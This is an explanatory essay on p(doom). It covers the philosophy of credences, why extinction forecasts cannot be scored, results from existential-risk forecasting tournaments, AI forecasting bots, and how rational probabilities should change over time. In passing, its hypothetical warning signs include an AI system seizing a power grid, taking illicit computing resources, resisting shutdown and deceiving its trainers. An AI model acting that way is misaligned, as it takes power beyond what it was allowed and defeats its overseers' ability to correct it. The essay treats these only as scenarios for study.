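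Mathematicians have proved this generally for continuous, strictly proper measures of accuracy. For any credences that break the probability rules, there are others that obey them and are more accurate however the world turns out. No alternative is more accurate than coherent credences in every outcome. Joyce concludes that incoherence is irrational, since Clara can know without any evidence about AI that other credences would have been more accurate than hers.

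The result depends on the measure. Suppose the penalty for each probability is its plain distance from the truth, and somebody gives a third each to prosperity, little change and catastrophe, exactly one of which will happen. Her total penalty will be 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 4/3. If she gave 0% to all three, it would be only 1, so incoherent probabilities can get a better score than coherent ones on this measure.

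Joyce argued in 2009 that such measures are unacceptable. He held that any coherent set of credences could be the only reasonable response to some body of evidence, and that people who hold such credences shouldn't expect different ones to be just as good. Alan Hájek criticised the argument and Richard Pettigrew defended it. Someone who already doubts the probability rules may feel that Joyce's argument assumes too much in favour of coherent credences. The accuracy argument also doesn't determine whether Clara's credence in extinction should be 25% or 2%.

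Graham Oddie objects that these measures give no credit for near misses. Suppose humanity dies out, and two forecasters had both given extinction 0%. The first was certain that a disaster would kill a billion people. The second gave that disaster 50% and no disaster 50%. Summed over the three outcomes, the Brier score is 2 for the first forecaster and 1.5 for the second, and lower scores are better. Oddie would say that the first forecaster was closer to the truth.

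### Chance, evidence and calibration

If extinction has an objective chance, a credence can match it exactly. Whether it has one depends on unresolved disputes about chance, and even if it does, a credence that differs from the chance can still be reasonable. Ben knew only that the bent coin's chance of heads was either 70% or 30%, so he was right to be 50% confident in heads, even though that matched neither possibility.

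People don't always deserve credit when their probability matches reality, either. Cosmos Institute coins the term "Gettier probability" for a credence that agrees with reality by luck, after the philosophical puzzle of beliefs that are true and justified but not true because of the justification. It accepts that someone's p(doom) could coincide with the real level of risk by accident. This is a fair warning against praising lucky guesses, but if there is an actual risk for the estimate to match, the estimate can also miss it and be wrong about the world.

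People more often fault a p(doom) for not fitting the evidence. This criticism assumes that evidence supports some credences better than others, though not necessarily exactly one. It doesn't require the event to be repeated, or even to have an outcome yet. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an example. Its author had assigned probabilities to 11 claims, reached about 37.5%, and cut this to 3.38% to allow for biases and other factors outside the model. A year later, when AI had neither destroyed humanity nor proved safe, the author called this way of adjusting the figure "completely wrong" and raised it.

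*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the evidence on AI can single out a number. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give a similar figure based on the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical. But suppose one framework predicts doom through deceptive AI, another predicts safety through strong institutions, and both fit everything observed so far equally well. The evidence then leaves the odds between them unchanged, so everyone keeps the probabilities they started with. Some news, such as a new model finding many unknown software flaws, could even move the two camps' estimates further apart.

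A commenter replied that arguments about doom rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and that an ideal reasoner could check all of these against an enormous amount of everyday evidence. The essayist answered that the amount of evidence makes no difference if both frameworks predict it equally well. That is mathematically correct, but a perfectly equal fit is a strong assumption. The two frameworks could easily make different predictions about how often models will deceive their trainers, and testing those predictions would favour one framework.

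The essay proposes that rival camps agree beforehand on a warning sign and on which way it should change their estimates. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. The testable conjectures that Cosmos Institute prefers could serve the same purpose. A test result that would make catastrophe more or less likely is evidence about p(doom), and anyone who states a number has to take it into account.

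Cosmos Institute points out that calibration applies to a series of forecasts. A forecaster who says 17% on hundreds of occasions is well calibrated at that level if about 17% of those events happen. With a single event the share is either 0 or 100%, so calibration can't show whether 17% was a good forecast. Even over a long series, calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide when to take an umbrella. For a one-off event, a record of good calibration can only be a reason to trust the forecaster, and a good record on elections may not carry over to extinction.

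### What people express with a probability

Cosmos Institute says that every p(doom) is a property of the speaker's state of mind and not of the world. Even if that is true, the speaker may still be talking about the world. In an example from Yalcin's *Epistemic Modals* (2007), Cleopatra says that Antony's fleet outnumbers the enemy's, which expresses her belief but is about ships. If she adds "probably", she expresses her confidence and is still talking about ships. Yalcin calls this view credal expressivism.

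He supports it with sentences that make no sense, such as "Suppose it is raining and it probably is not raining." If "probably" described the speaker's confidence, that sentence should make as much sense as "Suppose it is raining and I am confident that it isn't," which describes an ordinary mistake.

On this view, "it will probably rain" corresponds to a condition on credences, which people satisfy if they give rain more than 50%. It doesn't describe a further fact beyond the weather. Likewise, anyone with a credence above 10% satisfies the condition Hubinger's statement expresses, and by making the statement, he invites his listeners to satisfy it too. *Bayesian Expressivism (2012)* develops the view mainly as a claim about what people do with such language.

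De Finetti held a similar view about objective chance. As Schwarz (2025) explains in *De Finetti's Gambit*, he thought scientific talk of chance arises from symmetries in people's degrees of belief, such as when someone's credence in a series of results doesn't depend on the order of the results. If he was right, there is no independent chance of extinction for a credence to match, but Schwarz notes that few people have accepted his view.

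Expressivists have to explain what people disagree about. If Maya and Leo were only reporting their own confidence, both reports could be true and they would have nothing to argue over. An expressivist can say that they disagree because nobody can adopt both credences at once. If they sit on a committee that must choose one AI policy, and 10% and 1% justify different policies, they can't both get their way. In *Disagreement, Credences, and Outright Belief*, Palmira argues that a single definition of disagreement covers both conflicts between credences and conflicts between outright beliefs.

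Sarah Moss also denies that probability statements describe ordinary facts, but she treats them as things people can believe and even know. Her only answer to what makes "it's likely to rain" true is that it is likely to rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) want a more informative answer, and in *Belief about Probability* they hold that a credence is a belief about evidential probability. Such theories face a problem when people have different evidence. If Maya's 10% is about her evidence and Leo's 1% is about his, the two beliefs are compatible and the disagreement disappears again.

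They propose that people judge every probability statement by their own evidence at the time of judging. Someone alive after the September 2036 deadline would know that extinction hadn't happened, so they should call Maya's 10% false, even if it was entirely reasonable when she said it. So on this theory an outcome can show that a p(doom) was wrong. But the same person should also call Leo's 1% false, which doesn't help anyone choose between the two estimates.

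*Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) discusses a harder case. A reliable mathematician tells Amy that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. A perfect reasoner could work out from this evidence whether the package has arrived, but Amy can't. She can sensibly be 50% confident that it has, although she knows that the probability on her evidence is either 0 or 1. Lennertz replies that Amy can accept 50% as a guide to action without believing that it is the true probability. Priya could treat her 24.5% in the same way if the difficulty of alignment follows from facts that she already has but can't work through.

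## Scoring forecasters when the event is rare and nobody may be left to check

Maya thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction before September 2036. If somebody were certain to grade her forecast, she would expect to get her best logarithmic score by stating 10%. But if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to grade it.

Suppose a forecasting site will score her in September 2036 and pay her more the lower her penalty is. If her credence is p and she states x, the part of her expected penalty that anyone will ever record is

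(1 − p) × (−ln(1 − x)).

The other part of the usual formula, p × (−ln x), applies only in futures where neither the site nor Maya exists. The remaining part, (1 − p) × (−ln(1 − x)), is zero when x is 0 and rises with x, so her best report is 0%. Reporting 10% would give her an expected penalty of 0.095. Her credence affects only the multiplier, 1 − p, so 0% is also the best report for Leo, who believes 1%, and for somebody who believes 99%.

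Changing the scoring formula wouldn't help. If Maya is paid only when humanity survives, her payment can depend only on her forecast, so the same forecast pays best for everyone, whatever they believe.

The problem is milder for disasters that leave survivors. If s is the probability that somebody is still keeping score after the disaster, the best report under either the logarithmic or the Brier score is

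x = sp / (sp + 1 − p).

With a credence of 10%, Maya should say 5.3% if s is one half and 1.1% if s is one tenth.

Even if honest forecasters ignore the money, their records would still mislead readers, because those records will exist only in futures where humanity survived. In all of those futures, Leo's 1% scores better than Maya's 10%.

### Overestimates that hardly show

We could judge Maya and Leo by their records on questions other than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this won't reveal who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true chance of every event they forecast. These chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true chance. G does the same, except that he says 1% whenever the true chance is lower.

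F is the better forecaster, but their forecasts differ only on the 1% of events whose chance is below 1%. On those events, G's expected penalty is higher by about 0.0025 under the logarithmic score and 0.00003 under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the gap is about 0.000025 and 0.0000003. Luck has a far larger effect, since the score on a single event typically varies by about 0.5 under the logarithmic score and 0.2 under the Brier score, and this variation averages out only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that for a 95% chance of F outscoring G, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. Their estimates leave out constant factors, and including these raises the numbers to about two billion and two trillion.

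The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so one may get luckier questions. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels. For example, when an event with a 40% chance happens, they receive the same penalty. The numbers fall again if all the questions are about rare events.

| Events | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
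|---|---|---|
| Different events, chances from 0 to 100% | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Same events, chances from 0 to 100% | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Same events, chances from 0 to 1% | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If somebody gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chances are about one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, but her forecasts imply only a 5% probability of that. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling systematic overestimation of tail risks (the risks of rare events) "simply empirically undetectable". They are right about ordinary track records, which contain few rare events and seldom cover the same questions. Even a thousand rare events would test Maya's judgement only about events of those kinds, and that may be a poor guide to her judgement about extinction.

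Underestimates are easier to catch. Under the logarithmic score, a single event that happens after a forecast of 0% brings an infinite penalty. A forecaster with a wide range of estimates gets the best expected score by reporting their average, weighted by her confidence in each. This differs slightly from Narayanan and Kapoor's inference that she should report the high end. Suppose she is 90% confident that the chance of a disaster is 0.01% and 10% confident that it is 10%. The average is about 1%, a hundred times the value she thinks most likely. Reporting it doesn't exaggerate her view, because by the Principal Principle the average is her credence.

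The thought experiment also assumes that F never makes a mistake. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports on AI bots in Metaculus tournaments. Among the prize-winning bots of autumn 2025, those whose makers stopped them from giving very high or very low probabilities tended to score better, probably because one misread question, answered with near-certainty, can wipe out a season's gains. Real forecasters misread questions too, so in practice G may outscore someone who tries to be F.

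### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that tried to overcome both problems. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have outstanding records on short-range questions, and experts on AI and other threats.

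Participants forecast risks up to 2100 and answered dozens of shorter-range questions in what the Forecasting Research Institute calls a four-stage deliberative process. Nobody could pay them for being right about 2100, but the institute offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

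| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

Estimates varied a good deal around the median in each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics, which suggests that they disagreed partly about how dangerous the world is in general.

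Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as good Bayesians. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. That explanation fits the forecasts of the participants most worried about AI, which were extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years.

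There are also more ordinary explanations. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and one described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts weren't a random sample either. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

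The answer format may also have affected the forecasts. One commenter pointed out that in a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds rather than percentages gave extinction risks about a million times lower. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less affected, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a small fraction of the effect could be larger than the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

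### The first results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

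The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicts no change. That rule was hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest, so the organisers couldn't use accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates to trust, as they had hoped to. With only 38 questions, this result can't rule out a modest relationship, and the next batch won't be ready to score until 2030.

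Underestimating AI progress implies underestimating the danger only for superforecasters whose low risk estimates depended on slow progress. Omar gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within the decade, and puts the probability of extinction at 50% if it arrives and 1% if it doesn't. If faster progress persuades him to raise the 20% to 50%, his overall probability of extinction rises from 10.8% to 25.5%. Someone who expects superintelligence soon but is confident that it will be safe has much less reason to change her estimate.

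### Substitutes for the outcome

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. For example, a forecaster might score higher the closer she comes to a panel's median. The theory is that a panel of people who work hard will end up near the truth, so a forecaster can best predict their answer by working hard on the question herself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies.

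This method assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI extinction. Extra effort would uncover little evidence, and the tournament's published median of 0.38% is now an easy guess. If every member of a future panel repeated it, they would all get perfect scores even if the evidence supported 10%, and Maya would have to hide her real opinion to do well.

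In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. This may not support the lower numbers, because people often expect others to agree with them, and those who do will predict well if their own view is common. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it, which is consistent with this explanation.

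It is also easy to confuse a forecast of an event with a forecast of what people will say about it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after an error about a question of what people would say, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Institute's long-running panel of AI experts.

Another substitute is to find near-term questions on which worried and sceptical people expect different answers. Suppose the worried camp gives some warning sign a 30% chance of appearing by 2030, the sceptics give it 5%, and Ben trusts both camps equally. His trust in the worried camp should rise from 50% to 86% if the sign appears, but fall only to 42% if it doesn't.

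Such questions are hard to find because the camps agree about much of the near future. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants in the 2022 tournament agreed significantly more about near-term AI developments than about AI risk. In 2024 the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that extend well beyond AI. Benchmark results due by 2030 are unlikely to settle those differences.

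McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person which plausible events would most change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own probability of extinction from AI.

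On this method, a question is more valuable the more its answer is expected to change a person's forecast. Suppose Maya gives a 20% chance that an AI system will seize control of a power grid by 2030. If it does, she will raise her probability of extinction from 10% to 30%, and otherwise she will lower it to 5%. Learning the answer would reduce her expected logarithmic penalty by about 14%, while learning whether extinction will happen would reduce it to zero. A question about an almost impossible event would be less valuable, even if the event would change her forecast more.

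Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. But even the best of the 75 provided only 6.34% of the information that a perfect question would. It asks whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffective, so a yes answer would come only after many people had died. The next best, at 3.55%, asks about events by 2030 such as an AI system freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. The sample of eight forecasters is also very small, and nobody yet knows whether they will change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check when the questions begin to resolve.

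Researchers can also grade forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as those in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, because people will be around to count them. The superforecasters in the interview study evidently thought such harms informative, since they valued questions about concrete damage more than questions about alignment. But the most common disasters are the least like extinction. When a hospital system gives patients the wrong dose, researchers learn how carelessly people use AI, but not what would happen if a far more capable system resisted being switched off. A forecaster who predicts dosing errors very well could still be very bad at predicting what that system would do.

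### Can AI forecasters do better?

AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, and they have become good at it. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the probabilities forecasters give for events that haven't yet happened. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated from past progress that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, but it happened sooner. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which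 more often call for judgement about novel events.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans in this comparison answered once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself lists the age of the human data as a caveat. The other objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's current price, and the answers of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None demonstrably beat it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

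Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that Metaculus's team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. It seems well established that the best bots now forecast short-range questions roughly as well as skilled humans.

Skilled human forecasters, however, have kept underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics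 in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found one clear exception, a cybersecurity benchmark on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

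AI forecasters could make the problem of small probabilities easier to study. Some entries in ForecastBench have answered around 3,000 market questions, and about half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Researchers could give many systems thousands of questions about rare events at once and see which systems exaggerate the probabilities, which would be hard to do with human forecasters in a tournament.

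They couldn't do the same for extinction. The answer to every resolved question about human extinction has been "no". If developers train a system to score well on such questions, it will learn to answer 0%, just as Maya would if she cared only about the prize.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* tested two AI forecasters on questions further from their usual range. They gave a 7% and an 8.8% chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but it could come from shared assumptions, and the outcome may not be known until 2040. The blogger then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with checks on what data centres are doing, and the systems gave it 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind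 of question, noting that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He may be right, but he admits that it looks bad to reject their advice the first time it seriously challenges his own view.

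## How a stated probability should change over time

We can check whether Maya changes her 10% sensibly as news comes in, even though we can't yet check it against the outcome. Bayes' rule specifies how she should revise it after each piece of evidence, and also limits what she can expect her future probability to be.

Maya expected to move from 10% to 30% if an AI system seized a power grid by 2030, which she thought 20% likely, and to 5% otherwise. The average of these two future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, equals her credence today:

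0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

This always happens under Bayes' rule. Let H be extinction, and suppose the evidence must turn out in exactly one of the ways E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ. By the definition of conditional probability, P(Eᵢ) × P(H|Eᵢ) is P(H and Eᵢ). Adding up all the ways gives

P(E₁) × P(H|E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × P(H|Eₙ) = P(H and E₁) + … + P(H and Eₙ) = P(H).

The expected value of tomorrow's credence equals today's credence. This result is known as conservation of expected evidence, and mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

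If one result would raise Maya's credence, some other result must lower it. For example, if the seizure of a power grid would alarm her, each year without one should reassure her slightly.

### How likely a large rise can be

Let q be the probability Maya gives today to ever reaching 50%, and imagine that she stops revising at the moment she gets there. In those histories her credence ends at 50% or more, and in all the others it ends at 0 or more. The average must still be 10%, so

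0.10 ≥ q × 0.50, and therefore q ≤ 0.20.

Someone who currently gives extinction a 10% probability can give at most a 20% chance to ever reaching 50%. If she gave that a 30% chance, her current probability of extinction would have to be at least 15%, which is 30% times 50%. In general, someone whose probability is p can give at most a p/b chance to ever reaching a higher probability b.

| Credence today | Greatest chance of ever reaching 10% | Greatest chance of ever reaching 50% |
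|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | already there | 20% |

The limit also applies to falls in probability. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%. In the 2024 adversarial collaboration about AI risk, the sceptical group put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the worried group put it at 20%. Someone at 0.12% should be at least 99.4% sure that her estimate will never rise to 20%.

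### Carlsmith's argument

Joseph Carlsmith used these limits in 2023 to criticise a pattern he had noticed in others and in himself. A company releases a better AI model, people try it, and many of them become much more worried about catastrophe. That is reasonable if the model surprised them. But if they had expected AI to improve about this much, they should have been worried already.

His own example was his six-premise estimate of a 5% risk by 2070, in which he gave 65% to the first premise, that highly capable AI becomes possible. These figures implied that if it did, he would put the risk at about 8% (5/65) and be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than these figures implied.

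Carlsmith thinks the problem was that he accepted the argument without it feeling real. In April 2023, for instance, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, and the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. Reading about it made him feel more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet if asked a year earlier, he would have said that he would very probably see such an experiment.

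His worked example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". From a distance, she puts the probability of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. But suppose that with such a model in front of her she would really be at 50%. Her expected future credence is then

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42.

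She should raise her 18% now, unless she has a reason to distrust her later alarm.

Someone who expects to give a higher probability later shouldn't always adopt it now. Carlsmith's example is a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane. On AI, he usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he calls this a matter of judgement. He would also defer to a future self who turned out to be calmer. He warns people against defending an old number to look consistent, and says that if it was simply too low, they should admit that and change it.

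The argument is strongest against people who expect rapid progress, expect it to frighten them, and still give a low probability. It does not apply to Leo if he sincerely expects to stay near 1% after seeing much better models.

### Why reasonable credences often trend

A rational credence can be likely to rise a little as long as it has a smaller chance of falling a lot. Gregory Lewis, who writes about forecasting, pointed out that conservation of expected evidence requires only that the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero. Some people go further and conclude that a rational credence should never drift in a predictable direction. Yudkowsky has mocked people whose estimates move slowly in the same direction for years, and suggested that a better reasoner's estimates would look like a random walk.

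One of his examples is the 2022 French presidential election. A forecaster who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance in January might expect the next piece of news to either raise this to 63% or lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, the rise must be twice as likely as the fall. Such an imbalance is common when someone leans one way and expects to learn more, because she thinks the new evidence will probably support the side she already favours.

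Questions with a deadline often produce a long fall. Suppose Maya believes that extinction can come only after an unmistakable warning, such as an AI system that nobody can shut down. She gives a 20% chance to such a warning within ten years, equally likely in any year that hasn't yet had one, and a 50% chance that extinction soon follows it. That makes 10% in all. If no warning has come after t years, her credence should be

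0.5 × (1 − 0.8^((10 − t)/10)).

| Years without a warning | Probability of extinction by the deadline |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 7.2% |
| 5 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0% |

In four histories out of five, her estimate falls slowly to zero. In the fifth, it falls for a while and then jumps to 50%. Going to zero at once would ignore the chance of that jump, though an observer who saw her lower her estimate every year might think she was reluctant to admit she had been wrong.

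A credence can rise slowly for the same reason. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a forum post, describes someone who thinks AI will end in an apocalypse unless a researcher solves alignment first. Each year without a solution makes the apocalypse slightly more probable, and a proven solution would sharply lower the probability.

Even people who think doom unlikely can expect to become more worried for a time. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, about a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers' risk is 8%. A mile downstream, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then be 10%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely but probably safe is in a similar position. But the likely rise is only from 8% to 10%, so a passenger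 whose estimate jumps to 50% on seeing no sign must have learned something else or have started too low.

A steady trend in someone's credence can also come from updating too much rather than too slowly. A commenter on the forum post describes someone who hears several acquaintances say, one after another, that they have started to believe a claim. If the acquaintances all rely on the same evidence and he treats each announcement as new evidence, his credence will rise too high. He should then lower it somewhat, because extrapolating the rise would make the error worse.

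### Testing how much people move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test of whether people change their minds too much that doesn't require knowing what evidence they saw. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

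The proof takes two lines. Suppose a credence moves from p to p′, whose average is p. Then

average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p²

p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′) = average of p′² − p².

In Maya's power grid example, the expected movement is 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 0.01. Her uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.09 to an average of 0.08.

When she learns the answer, her uncertainty will be zero, so her expected movement over the whole period is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. A change of one percentage point contributes 0.01², or 0.0001. If she always moved by one point at a time, she should expect about 900 moves.

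Thomas Kwa made a similar calculation in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. Someone who starts at 50% needs an average of 2,500 one-point moves to reach 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, they would make four or five moves a week. Maya would make between one and two.

Actual movement can differ greatly from these averages, as a commenter called Lawrence objected. Someone who starts at 1% needs 99 one-point moves on average to reach 0% or 100%, but half the time her first move takes her to zero. Larger changes also use up movement much faster, since one ten-point move counts as much as a hundred one-point moves. If doom would come without warning, a person at 50% might lower her estimate by only about 0.1 points a week for ten years. In Maya's warning example, four histories out of five are quiet, and total movement in each of those is about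 0.001 if she revises once a year. In the fifth, it is about 0.45.

Kwa and Lawrence eventually agreed that frequent one-point changes can be rational if evidence arrives in many small pieces, but that nobody should try to make such changes for their own sake. Kwa thinks AI news arrives this way. For example, after a model's release, researchers first see its benchmark results, then learn how it behaves in use, and months later find out whether they can detect it deceiving them.

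### What the test has found

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half, so excessive movement seems to be partly a personal trait. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much during sports matches, and only about 1% too much when very small trades were excluded.

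Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found a far larger excess in people's expectations about their wages, which moved more than five times as much as they should have. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) presents experiments and market data suggesting that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If this also holds for AI, people probably react too much to weekly headlines and too little to the rare events that should change their minds.

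The test works much better for groups than for individuals. Someone who starts at 10% would need a total movement of more than 1.64, equivalent to 164 moves of ten points, to fail the test at the 95% level under Augenblick and Rabin's published limit. A single history can't show that she moved too little, because a slow slide to zero may be rational.

The bound on large changes can reveal more. Suppose Maya's probability goes from 10% to 30% and back to 10%, twice. The chance of each rise is at most 1/3 and the chance of each fall is at most 7/9, so she should have given the whole sequence no more than a 7% chance beforehand. This is a reason to suspect that she reasoned badly, but it doesn't prove it.

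Careless reporting also adds movement. If Maya's stated numbers vary randomly around her real credence by about two percentage points, each report adds 0.0008 to her expected movement. After about 110 reports, this noise alone adds as much movement as ten years of evidence should. Carlsmith describes having days when he can't see how AI could go well and days when the argument for doom seems oddly specific. He wonders whether people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they remember.

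### When a predictable change is not a mistake

Conservation of expected evidence assumes that a person has worked out what her existing evidence implies, will remember it, and will update on new evidence by Bayes' rule. People often don't meet these conditions.

Carlsmith's 5% looked too low after he divided it by 65%, although he had observed nothing new about AI. This is a form of logical uncertainty, which new arguments can resolve without new data. But if Leo can predict that reading a certain book will persuade him, he should ask why he isn't partly persuaded now. He may expect good arguments, or he may only expect the author to be eloquent. If he only expects eloquence, his future opinion deserves no more deference than the nervous flyer's.

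The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further and argues that rational people can expect their credences to move in a particular direction when evidence is ambiguous, meaning hard to interpret. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* describes his main example before criticising it. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make an English word, as P_A_ET can to make "planet". A fair coin toss has determined whether her string has a solution, so her credence that it does starts at 50%. If there is a word, she has a 50% chance of finding it.

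On the standard view, failing to find a word should lower her credence to 1/3. She fails three quarters of the time, so her expected credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3, which is still 50%. Dorst thinks that strings with a hidden word look subtly more like words. If there is a word and Haley misses it, he says, she should respond to that look by going up to 2/3, even though she can't tell for certain that the string has it. Her expected credence is then

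1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.583.

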